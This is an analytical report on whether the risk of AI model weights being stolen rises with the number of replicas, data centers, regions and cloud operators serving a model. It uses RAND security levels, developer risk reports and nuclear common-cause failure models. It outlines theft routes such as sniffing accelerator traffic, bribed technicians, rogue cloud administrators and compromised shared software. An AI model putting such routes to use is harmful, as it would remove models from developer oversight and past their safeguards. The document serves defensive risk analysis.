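# Does the risk of AI model weight theft grow with the number of copies and sites?

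## Where copies of a served model sit and what counts as losing them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model consists of a very long list of these numbers and a comparatively short description of how to combine them. Weight theft means copying the weights without the right to do so, which lets the thief run the model on other machines without the developer's oversight. Companies that sell access to a model keep identical copies of its weights on many machines, often in several countries and in buildings that belong to other firms. Each additional copy gives a thief another place to try, but how much it adds to the chance of a theft is less obvious and depends on how thefts happen.

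RAND (2024), an American research organisation with long ties to national security work, studied how AI companies could protect their models and singled out the weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about making a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy. These figures are for old models, but weights are worth stealing because making a model costs far more than running one.

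### Why serving takes many usable copies

Serving a model, also called inference, means running it to answer users' requests. When the service starts, a server loads the weights into its main memory and then into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The weights stay there because the chips use them to generate every token.

Encryption gives only limited protection to a model in use. A company can encrypt the file on disk and the traffic between machines, but the chip has to compute with unencrypted weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that the weights lie unencrypted in the accelerator's memory even under confidential computing, a hardware feature that seals a program off from the owner of the machine. The feature restricts who can read that memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly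 10 to 20%, and write that most inference runs without the feature. They have some reason to emphasize gaps in the existing defence because they are presenting their own, which scrambles the layout of the weights in memory, but the chip needs unencrypted weights however good their defence is.

One running copy of a model can answer only so many people at once, so a company with millions of users needs many copies. It will also want them in more than one place, to answer quickly and keep the service running if a data center fails. Jain and colleagues contrast this with training, during which the weights change constantly and stay inside a few tightly managed clusters. After training, the company copies a fixed version to rented accelerators and leaves it there for long periods.

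An attacker on that rented hardware might be another customer on a neighbouring machine, control an accelerator on the same high-speed network, or have physical access to the server. In Hermes, an earlier research demonstration cited by Jain and colleagues, a passive listener rebuilt a neural network without loss from the traffic between a computer and its accelerator. This is one way the number of sites could matter, because the listener has to be at the particular machine, and mostly different people can get to the machines in different data centers.

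### Replicas, nodes, sites, regions and operators

"Copy" can mean several things, and whether risk grows with the number of copies depends on which of them one counts.

A replica is one complete running copy of a model. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are too big for a single chip, so a replica usually spreads over several chips and often over several servers. A node is one server, which holds all or part of a replica. A site is one data center with its own building, guards and local staff. A region is a group of sites that a cloud company offers as one location, normally within one country. The operator is the firm that runs a site, and it may not own the model.

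Nodes sit inside sites, and sites inside regions. A replica normally sits within one site, because its chips exchange data constantly and so are kept in the same building. Operators don't fit this hierarchy, since one operator may run sites in many regions, and a developer may rent from several operators in the same city.

RAND puts the storage size of frontier models in the terabytes, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the weights of Claude models as "multi-terabyte". Neither gives a figure precise enough to calculate with, so every number in the example below is an assumption for illustration.

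Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. If a quarter of that memory is needed for conversations in progress, 150 gigabytes are left for weights. Dividing 2,000 by 150 gives 13.3, so a replica needs at least 14 chips. If servers come with eight chips each, a replica takes two servers, or 16 chips. Suppose also that the company has 96,000 chips, split equally among 12 sites.

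| Unit | Illustrative count | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 96,000 | assumed |
| Nodes | 12,000 | 8 chips per node |
| Replicas | 6,000 | 2 nodes per replica |
| Sites | 12 | assumed; 500 replicas at each |
| Regions | 4 | 3 sites per region |
| Operators | 2 | assumed |

The fleet holds 12,000 terabytes of weights, but a thief needs only 2 terabytes. The table leaves out stored files, such as the master copy and backups, any one of which would be just as useful to a thief.

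The number of replicas can double without any change to buildings, guards or networks. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. At half the size, the weights need seven chips and fit on one server, so the same 96,000 chips hold 12,000 replicas, twice as many as before. If anything, the smaller file is quicker to steal. Suppose instead that the company keeps the original size and opens a fifth region, with three more sites of the same kind under a new operator. Replicas, sites and regions all rise by a quarter, and operators by half. People who think risk follows replicas and people who think it follows operators will disagree about how much this raises the risk, even before they look at any evidence.

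### How widely companies spread their models

Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, on four services: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and its own direct service. Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 were on the same four. Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security customers, runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance and works from an accredited network. These listings show that at least three outside companies offer the models, but they name services rather than locations, so the number of sites can't be determined from them.

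Jain and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral as developers that give up physical control of the hardware on which their models run. The developer still controls the software that serves the model, but the cloud company owns the servers, cables and switches, and the developer has limited means of checking who else can reach them.

Some of these copies matter much more than others. Anthropic applies its stronger protections to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but does not require them for Haiku 4.5. RAND excludes any model whose developer has already published the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

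### What counts as a loss

Stealing one copy of a model's weights gives a thief as much as stealing every copy, and nobody can undo the theft. These two facts shape all the probability models that follow.

Replicas of a model are identical, so a thief who has copied one gains nothing from copying another. Customer records spread over 12 data centers are different, because a burglar who empties one center gets perhaps a twelfth of the records, and a second burglary adds to the damage. A company that perfectly defends 11 of the 12 sites holding its model still loses the model if the twelfth fails, so the risk to measure is the chance of at least one successful theft anywhere.

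When a replica spans several nodes, a thief who copies the weights from one server may get only half of the model. If the company divides the weights the same way everywhere, the thief can get the missing half from the matching server in any replica.

RAND cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and considers at least one of these, perhaps both, a permanent leak of a model that was then among the best. Once a file is on machines the developer does not control, the developer cannot confirm that anyone has deleted it. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but the developer can speed this up only by building a better one itself.

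In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including one called Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors never had access to the weights. They could use the model only while the key worked. If they had copied the weights, disabling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

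A thief who steals a model's weights also avoids its safeguards, because the filters that block dangerous requests are separate from the weights. As of August 2026, Anthropic offered its model Mythos 5 by invitation only. Fable 5, according to the same commentary, has identical weights and broader filters. A thief who copied Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5, so the two are one model when counting exposed copies.

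Loss here does not include distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. RAND includes distillation among the dangers to weights, but a distiller uses the model as a customer and gets much the same answers whether it is served from one region or 20, so the number of sites has little effect on this risk.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity" by resources and skill, and defines five security levels for defenders. Security level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateurs, and SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states. The most important boundary at present is between SL3 and SL4. A company at SL3 can keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing, but it cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers, which SL4 and SL5 are meant to do.

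The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies about how feasible each route to the weights would be for each class of attacker. The published scores are rough averages, and most specialists commented on only a minority of the routes. This is a sensible way to compare defences when almost no thefts are on record, but it does not give a yearly probability of theft, and neither does a statement that a company is "at SL3".

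### Where the leading companies stand

In the February report Anthropic describes its protections under the name ASL-3, a tier in the company's own system that is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. The tier covers cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It leaves out state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable means, and "sophisticated insiders", by which Anthropic means people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. (Whether a cloud company's staff belong among the insiders is a point of dispute, which the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* takes up.)

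Anthropic names ten controls. It caps the rate at which data leaves sensitive networks, separates networks of different sensitivity, blocks the writing of weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. A second employee must approve access to the weights, only company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain them, and staff devices run only pre-approved software. Employees log in with hardware keys, and privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Anthropic also monitors its whole infrastructure centrally for anomalies. These ten are a selection, since its earlier post, *Activating ASL3 protections*, mentions more than 100 controls. That post also calls the caps on outgoing data preliminary.

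The list includes two kinds of protection. Hardware keys and second approvals work the same way wherever the weights are, so a flaw in them would expose every site at once. Caps on outgoing data and barriers between networks have to work on each network separately, including those owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so one of them can fail in one place without failing elsewhere.

In Appendix 6.4 of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says it expects weight security to get harder, partly because the attack surface grows as new computing capacity arrives from providers of uneven security maturity. It also expects attackers to improve faster than defences, and theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways of exploiting its models, but these reasons are unrelated to location.

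This statement deserves some weight because a developer is conceding that its own expansion adds security risk. It is weaker evidence than it may sound, because a larger attack surface gives attackers more places to try but does not determine how often they succeed. The emphasis on uneven maturity also suggests that the concern is more about the least secure providers than about the number of providers. Outsiders cannot assess the risk much further because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six.

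On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It attributed the ratings to two unnamed people, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) repeats the rating from the same Financial Times story, so it is not independent support.

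The rating is easy to believe for Anthropic because the company's own account supports it, although its objection has some merit, since an outside reviewer can miss strengths as well as weaknesses. Anthropic claims protection against most non-state attackers but not against determined states, which is close to a description of SL3. In August it added that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. The case for OpenAI's rating rests on the reviews and on Rosen.

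The companies that run the most valuable replicas are probably vulnerable to theft by a capable state, and they are adding sites. Suppose the company in the example opens a thirteenth. The risk this adds depends on how thieves usually succeed. If they mostly exploit weaknesses specific to one site, such as a bribed technician or a badly configured local network, the new site adds about as much risk as the twelfth did, and total risk rises nearly linearly with the number of sites. If they mostly exploit the software, keys and central staff that all the sites share, most of the risk was there with the first site and the thirteenth adds little.

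## If every site fails separately, risk grows almost in a straight line

The simplest way to estimate how much risk a thirteenth site adds is to assume that thieves succeed only through weaknesses specific to one site, and that a theft at one site doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. Let p be the own-site risk, the yearly chance that someone steals the weights from a given site through such a weakness, and let n be the number of sites.

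Each site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Because the sites are independent, the chance that all of them do is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The company loses its weights in every other case, so the yearly chance of theft is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is slightly less than np, because np counts a year with two successful thefts twice. Such years are rare when np is small, so the two values are very close.

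No public data give p for model weights, so the table uses an illustrative value of 0.2%, or one theft in 500 years of running one site.

| Sites | Simple sum (np) | Yearly chance of theft | Percentage points added by one more site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.20 |
| 12 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.18 |
| 500 | 100% | 63% | 0.07 |

The thirteenth site adds almost exactly as much risk as the first. The risk added by each new site shrinks noticeably only when theft from at least one site is already likely, because an extra site changes the outcome only in years when the weights aren't stolen from any other site. A company choosing between 12 and 50 sites can treat risk as proportional to the number of sites.

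### Unequal sites and longer periods

Sites can differ widely in security, from the rented, shared data centers that Jain and colleagues describe to purpose-built SL5 facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such facilities, with one-way network links, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses. So a company that serves the public will run mostly on more ordinary sites.

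When sites have different risks, the chance of no theft at any site is the product of each site's chance of avoiding theft, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Suppose 11 sites have an own-site risk of 0.1% and the twelfth has 2%. The total is 3.1%, and the one bad site accounts for nearly two thirds of it. Another good site would raise the total to 3.2%, while another bad one would raise it to 5.0%. The sum of the sites' risks is a better guide to the total here than the number of sites.

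Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding sites. Over T years the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(nT), so the risk depends on the total number of site-years. If p is 0.2%, 12 sites running for three years have a 7% chance of at least one theft, and 50 sites running for ten years have the same 63% chance as 500 sites running for one. This assumes that each year is independent of the others, which is doubtful. A weakness that nobody fixes carries over from one year to the next, so a site that had no theft last year is more likely than average to have none this year. The formula therefore somewhat overstates the risk over a long period.

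### Limits that hold whatever the sites have in common

Independence is a strong assumption, but we can put limits on the risk without it. Even when nothing is known about how several events are related, the chance that at least one happens is no lower than the chance of the most likely event and no higher than the sum of all the chances (or 100%, if the sum is larger). Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) set out these limits in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

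To apply this to weights, we have to include in each site's risk every way of stealing them there, even ways that would also work elsewhere. The event is best defined as an opening that a thief could use, since a thief needs to steal the weights only once. If each site's risk is 0.2%, the total risk is then between 0.2% and 2.4% for 12 sites, and between 0.2% and 10% for 50 sites.

The lower limit applies when all the sites are open to a thief whenever one is, so extra sites add no risk. The upper limit applies when no two sites are ever open in the same year, so risk grows in a straight line with the number of sites. These limits match the two sides of the dispute about whether more copies mean more risk, and both are mathematically possible.

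Assuming that sites fail independently is close to assuming the worst case. It gives a risk of 2.37% for the 12 sites, just below the upper limit of 2.40%. Two rare, unrelated events hardly ever happen in the same year, so there is almost no overlap to subtract.

Ferson and colleagues also show how to narrow the range for two events when the direction of the dependence is known. If trouble at one site can only make trouble at the other more likely, the formula for independent events gives the maximum total risk. The same is true of many sites if learning that some are safe never makes the rest look less safe. They give a shared vendor and a shared service history as reasons to expect positive dependence, and data centers that run one developer's serving software seem a similar case. Negative dependence would put the total between 2.37% and 2.40%, which is too narrow a range to matter, so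 the main uncertainty is how far the total falls below the independent figure.

Nuclear engineers have tried to measure this kind of overlap for neighboring reactors. Fleming (2011), in *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*, reports a 1983 study of the Seabrook power station, then planned with two reactors. The estimated frequency of core damage was 2.3 in 10,000 per year for one reactor and 4.3 in 10,000 for the station, slightly less than double. The estimate for damage to both reactors was 0.32 in 10,000 per year. That is about 600 times higher than if the reactors failed independently, but it makes the station's total only 7% lower than the sum of the two reactors' separate frequencies.

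Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report a newer US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study of a site with two nearly identical reactors. Damage to both was about 10% as frequent as damage to a given one, so the frequency of damage to at least one was about 5% lower than the sum of the two reactors' separate frequencies. The overlap varied greatly with the cause. Power failures that damaged one reactor seldom damaged both, but in the strongest earthquakes, damage to one always came with damage to the other.

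These figures come from models, since neither site has had such an accident. Seabrook's owner cancelled the second unit, and Fleming advises taking the numbers "with a grain of salt". Both studies also assumed that an earthquake damages similar parts in both units in the same way, which probably exaggerates the overlap. And nobody was trying to make the reactors fail, so there is no reason to expect the same 10% for weights. But as with the reactors, two sites can be far from independent and still have a combined risk close to double that of one. Risk stays nearly flat only if most of what threatens one site threatens the others at the same time, as a flaw in shared software might (the next section models this shared risk).

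### What to count

The NRC's safety goals refer to the risk from a "plant", and its staff have usually applied them to one reactor at a time, although people living nearby are exposed to the risk from everything on the site. The staff considered this reasonable while sites had at most three reactors, but proposals for plants made of many small reactors reopened the question of whether to assess reactors individually. Fleming argues for measuring risk per site-year, because a figure per reactor-year makes sense only for events that strike each reactor separately.

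The equivalent mistake with weights is to count each replica as a separate risk. Suppose a building holds 1,000 replicas, and someone gives each an independent 0.2% risk of theft per year. The formula then gives an 86% annual chance of theft from that building. But the replicas share walls, staff and software, and a technician who can get to one can probably get to hundreds. If every opportunity to steal one replica is also an opportunity to steal the rest, the building's annual risk is still 0.2%.

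Choosing a smaller risk per replica doesn't solve the problem. If a building with a thousand replicas has a 0.2% risk, assigning each replica a thousandth of that gives the right total today. But halving the size of the model would double the number of replicas on the same chips, which would double the calculated risk to 0.4% even if nothing else changed.

Counting sites has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a badly protected machine at a site that is well protected on average. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate route for attackers, which stays open however well the company protects everything else. Its benchmark for SL2 already calls for keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. Suppose a site has 1,000 servers, of which 990 run an identical, centrally managed setup and ten were configured by hand.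 The 990 are likely to be safe or unsafe together, so they count roughly as one target. The other ten may each have a different flaw, so the site has about 11 targets, whereas counting sites would give one and counting servers would give 1,000.

The right unit to count also depends on the cause of the failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) considers control systems in nuclear plants where three components follow the same procedures but only two share a location. It assigns the components to overlapping groups, one for each shared feature. Similarly, a data center belongs to one group with its operator's other sites and to another with every site that runs the developer's software. It therefore makes sense to count sites when the threat is bribed guards, and operators when it is a dishonest administrator with access to all of an operator's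 sites.

When each node holds only part of the model, the risk has to be calculated differently, because a thief must collect every part. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) analyses this for networks in which many participants run a model together. An attacker who controls a small fraction of the machines is unlikely to receive every part at once, but can leave and rejoin under new identities until they have them all. If the model is split into S parts, the chance of success grows roughly as the S-th power of the time spent trying, until it nears certainty.

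The same effect appears in a fleet that splits every replica in the same way across two servers. If, again for illustration, each server has an independent 0.01% chance of losing its half in a given year, a fleet of 500 replicas has a 4.9% chance of losing at least one copy of the first half, and the same chance for the second. The chance of losing both is 4.9% of 4.9%, or 0.24%. Doubling the fleet to 1,000 replicas raises that to 0.91%, nearly four times as high. Independence is hard to believe inside one building, where someone who has broken into one server can often reach the next. If losing one half makes losing the other more likely, the chance for 500 replicas could be anything from 0.24% to 4.9%, and at 4.9% splitting the model gives no protection.

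### Whether new sites draw new attacks

So far p has been fixed for each site, but it also depends on how often people attack the site. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the chance of at least one success. Suppose attackers make m attempts a year on the model, and each succeeds with probability s, whichever site it targets. The yearly chance of theft is then 1 − (1 − s)^m, which does not depend on the number of sites.

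The table compares three assumptions about attempts, with s set at 0.2% for illustration. All three start from 12 attempts on 12 sites.

| Attempts per year | 12 sites | 24 sites | 48 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, however many sites there are | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| One for each site | 2.4% | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| Six, plus one for every two sites | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.8% |

In the first row, doubling the sites halves the attempts on each one. Own-site risk falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the total stays the same. The straight line therefore depends on the assumption that a new site attracts additional attackers.

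The first row also tacitly assumes that a second attempt on the same site is as likely to succeed as the first. If a site either has a usable weakness or does not, repeated attempts on it are wasted, and an attacker benefits from having more sites to try. Suppose each site has a 0.2% chance of having one and attackers can make 12 attempts. The total risk is 0.6% with three sites and 2.4% with 12. With 24 it is still 2.4%, because the attackers can try only half of them. Risk rises in a straight line until there are as many sites as attempts, and then it stops rising.

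The attacker probably determines which side of that point a company is on. Untargeted attacks are cheap and automated, so every new site will be attacked too, but a company at SL3 should withstand nearly all of these attacks. The most capable states are more selective. RAND writes of only a "handful" of top-priority operations by such states, and says the leading states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the next class down. It also cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. These numbers cover all targets, so one AI company would face only some of the operations, perhaps fewer than it has sites.

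That is a weak reason to expect the number of attempts by the most dangerous attackers to grow more slowly than the number of sites, and to think the straight line overstates the risk a typical new site adds. It is weak because RAND's figures measure what states can do, and nobody has published a count of attempts on AI companies. RAND also points out that once a state has built its tools, another attack takes few extra resources, so the number of attempts may not be fixed.

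Even if the number of attempts is fixed, the total risk stays level only if the new site is as hard to break into as the old ones. Suppose attackers spread their 12 attempts at random over 13 sites, and an attempt on the new site succeeds 2% of the time instead of 0.2%. The total risk rises from 2.4% to 4.0%, and it would rise further if the attackers could tell which site was easiest to break into. If an attempt on the new site succeeds only 0.02% of the time, the total risk falls to 2.2%, because some attempts go to the new site instead of easier targets.

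## Shared software, keys and management: modelling failures that strike every site

Nuclear plants keep spare pumps and generators so that a single breakdown does little harm, but a single cause can sometimes disable all the spares together. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. The sites that serve a model share several possible causes of such failures. They run the same serving software and are usually controlled through one control plane, the central software and accounts that start, update and manage machines across a fleet. They may also all trust one signing key, a secret that a service uses to issue credentials that other systems accept as genuine. Intruders have used stolen signing keys against cloud services.

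### The beta-factor model

The simplest model divides a component's failures between causes peculiar to it and causes that disable every component in its group. Let Q be the total probability that a given component fails, and let β (beta) be the fraction of Q that comes from the common causes. Then

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where (1 − β)Q is the chance that the component fails by itself and βQ is the chance that the whole group fails. The model has no room for a cause that disables half the group. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts, notes that plant owners have mostly replaced it with finer models, but that it can be useful when information is limited. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, describe it as the normal approach for Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors.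 Information about weight theft is very limited, so it is a reasonable place to start.

For weights, the component is a site and the failure is a theft. The site's own part of the risk is p, as before. The common part is the shared risk q, the yearly chance that someone steals the weights through something all the sites have in common. The company keeps its weights for the year only if the common cause does not strike and no site fails by itself. If these events are independent, the yearly chance of theft P with n sites is

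P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

The table uses an illustrative shared risk of 2% and two illustrative values of p.

| Sites | P if p = 0.2% | P if p = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 12 | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 19.8% | 3.9% |

When p is 0.2%, the sites' own risks together equal the shared risk at 10 sites. This crossover count is roughly q divided by p, so it rises to 100 when p is 0.02%. Most of a company's risk comes from what its sites share if it has far fewer sites than the crossover count, and from the sites themselves if it has far more, with a gradual shift in between.

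The shared risk doesn't make a new site any safer. If p is 0.2%, the thirteenth site adds 0.19 percentage points to the total risk, almost the same as the 0.20 it would add if there were no shared risk. Those points are about 4% of the total, compared with 8% without the shared risk. Another site therefore adds little in proportion to the total, but a company that expects a theft to be disastrous may still care about the 0.19 points.

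In a large fleet, the number of sites matters unless β is very close to one. Since q is βQ and p is (1 − β)Q, the crossover count is β/(1 − β). If half of each site's risk comes from common causes, the crossover count is one. At 90% it is nine, and at 99% it is 99. At a company with 50 sites, common causes would therefore have to account for about 98% of each site's risk to make up even half of the company's total risk.

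### Causes that hit one operator, country or region

Some causes of failure, such as a dishonest administrator at one cloud company, affect several sites but not all. The Marshall–Olkin model handles such cases by treating failures as the result of shocks that arrive at random times.

Each type of shock has a rate λ (lambda), the average number per year, and a list of the components it destroys. A component fails when the first shock that lists it arrives. The weights are stolen when the first shock of any type arrives. The chance of no shock in T years is e^(−ΛT), where Λ (capital lambda) is the sum of all the rates and e is about 2.718. The rate of a shock that hits 12 sites is counted once in this sum, just as it is for a shock that hits one site.

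The combined formula above is a special case, with one type of shock for each site and one that hits every site. When rates are small, they nearly equal yearly probabilities (a 2% yearly chance corresponds to a rate of 0.0202), so we can keep using probabilities.

The general form of the model allows a separate shock for every possible combination of sites, which means 4,095 rates for 12 sites. Nobody could estimate that many, so an analyst has to choose groups of sites that have something real in common and ignore the rest. Here is one choice of groups for the example company, with its four regions now spread over three countries. All the risks are illustrative.

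| Layer | Example of a cause | Number | Yearly risk for each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | flaw in the developer's serving software | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Operator | dishonest administrator at a cloud company | 2 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Country | secret legal order | 3 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Region | badly configured regional network | 4 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Site | bribed technician | 12 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

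The last column adds up to 6.7%. The exact figure comes from multiplying the chances of escaping every cause. If a, c and r are the yearly risks for each operator, country and region, and A, C and R are the numbers of each, then

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − a)^A (1 − c)^C (1 − r)^R (1 − p)^n

which is 6.5% here. A thirteenth site in an existing region adds 0.19 points. A thirteenth site that also brings a new region, country and operator adds 1.02 points, more than five times as much, although the number of sites rises by one in both cases.

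This method is better than choosing between counting sites and counting operators, because it includes both. But it needs five guesses instead of the simple formula's two, and analysts also have to use judgement to choose the groups. The NRC handbook lists what nuclear analysts have to consider when they form a group (service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance), but NRC staff have no guidance on how to weigh these when, say, two machines have different manufacturers and the same maintenance crew. Some of their models put the same generator in several overlapping groups, which can count the same cause twice. An analyst using the table above could make the same mistake by entering a corrupt administrator under both "operator" and "site".

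### The alpha-factor model

Another way to cut down the number of parameters is to sort events by how many components they hit, without asking which ones. In a group of m components, let n_k be the number of recorded events in which exactly k of them failed. The alpha factor α_k is that number divided by the number of all failure events:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

The alpha factors add up to one, and 12 sites require 12 of them instead of 4,095 rates. The NRC uses this model for its own plant studies, mainly because analysts can calculate the factors directly from records.

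The NRC then converts the factors into probabilities with formulas that depend on how plants schedule their tests. Those schedules have no counterpart for weights, but the definition of the factors is enough to estimate a company's risk. Suppose investigators had recorded 100 openings that a thief could have used at companies with three sites each, of which 70 exposed one site, 10 exposed two and 20 exposed all three. The alpha factors are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and an average opening exposes 1.5 sites. If each site has a 1% yearly chance of being open to theft, the three sites' risks add up to 3%. That sum counts each opening 1.5 times on average, so the company should expect about 0.02 separate openings a year, or a risk of roughly 2% that at least one site is open to theft.

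In general, the total risk is close to the sum of the sites' risks divided by the average number of sites that one opening exposes. This gives the two limits from the previous section when every opening exposes only one site or when every opening exposes all of them.

So an analyst needs to know how many sites a typical opening exposes, and this number can change as the fleet grows. A flaw in shared software exposes only the sites that are still unpatched. The binomial failure rate model, another standard tool in nuclear work, covers this case by assuming that when a shock arrives, each component fails independently with some probability. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance that a thief obtains a working attack on the serving software, and a 10% chance that any given site is still unpatched then. The risk is 0.2% with one site, 1.4% with 12 and just under 2% with 50, and adding more sites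 cannot raise it above 2%. A small company would see its risk climb with each new site and might conclude that the cause was local, although the flaw is in software that all the sites share.

### How engineers estimate the parameters

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at American reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts start from an estimate that pools many kinds of equipment, then adjust it using 15 years of records for each component, so the estimate for a component with few recorded failures stays close to the pooled figure. Using this method, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that when electric pumps fail to start, about 1.1% of failure events in a pair affect both pumps.

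The figure for these pumps shows that β can be very small even in systems with nearly identical components, but it is weak evidence about β for weight theft. Pumps often fail because a part wears out, and wear doesn't cause theft. If data centers did behave like these pumps, nearly all the risk would be specific to a site.

Even for pumps, the estimate depends heavily on what caused the failure. When Ma and colleagues separated the events by cause, the share that hit both pumps was 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or debris. Across all types of equipment, the environmental figures ranged from about the same as the general estimate to 16 times as high. The starting estimates also varied by type of component. Those for strainers, which filter cooling water, were two to three times higher than the pooled ones, while those for pumps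 and generators were 40 to 70% lower.

Fewer new events are also being recorded. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 and 13 for 2017 to 2020, and only two of those 13 were complete failures of a group. This is good news about reactors, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make the estimates steadily harder to produce. The nuclear industry is struggling to measure β for its pumps even with decades of systematic reporting, while the public record for weights consists of the one or two leaks that RAND counted.

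The NRC handbook reports that about 10% of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021 involved similar components in different reactor units. The NRC therefore tells its analysts to multiply the usual factors by 0.1 when the components belong to different units, until better estimates exist. The database records events unit by unit, so staff had to infer which ones affected more than one unit, and the handbook calls the adjustment a key uncertainty. The adjustment does fit the common-sense view that machines in the same place, run by the same crew, share more failures than machines in different places. Two servers in one data center probably have a much higher β than two data centers do.

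This comparison is weakest for software, where it would be most useful. Since fiscal year 2024, laboratory staff have been exploring whether operating records can support such estimates for digital control systems, and that work was still under way in July 2026. Ma and colleagues make a distinction that helps with AI fleets. An alpha factor is suitable for two copies of a program that may fail together because they contain the same mistake. If many systems depend on one program, they recommend putting that dependency into the model explicitly. A control plane that manages every site is such a dependency, so an analyst should list it by name and estimate the chance that someone takes it over, instead of guessing an average β for the fleet.

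The Unified Partial Method, used by British engineers, may offer a way to set β without records. Analysts score how well a system's defences, such as physical separation and staff training, protect it against common causes, and convert the scores into a value for β. Someone could build a similar scale for data centers, but like RAND's security levels, it would rest on expert judgement.

### Why overlap hurts uptime and helps secrecy

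Nuclear engineers try to reduce β, and it is tempting to copy them. For weights, this can be a mistake.

Suppose a plant has three pumps, any one of which is enough, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, the chance is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Now suppose a company has three sites, each with a 1% yearly risk of theft. If the sites are independent, the yearly chance that the weights are stolen from at least one of them is 3.0%. If a tenth of each site's risk comes from a common cause, the chance falls to 2.8%.

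The plant loses its cooling only when every pump fails, while the company loses its weights when any site fails. If the risk to each pump or site stays the same, a larger shared cause makes it more likely that all of them fail together and less likely that at least one fails. Twenty independent sites with a 1% risk each have a total risk of 18.2%. If nine-tenths of each site's risk comes from a common cause, the shared risk q is 0.9%, each site's separate risk p is 0.1%, and the total is about 2.9%.

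All this depends on keeping the risk at each site fixed. Adding a new shared weakness on top of the existing ones raises the total, as it would for pumps. The reversal applies when a company replaces separate risks with a common one, for example by moving patching and account management from local teams to a central team. This slightly reduces the separate risk at every site but adds some shared risk. If it cuts each site's separate risk by 0.1 points, it is worthwhile with 12 sites if it adds less than about 1.2 points of shared risk, and with 50 sites if it adds less than about 5. So the case for central management gets stronger as the number of sites grows, at least if the aim is to keep the weights secret.

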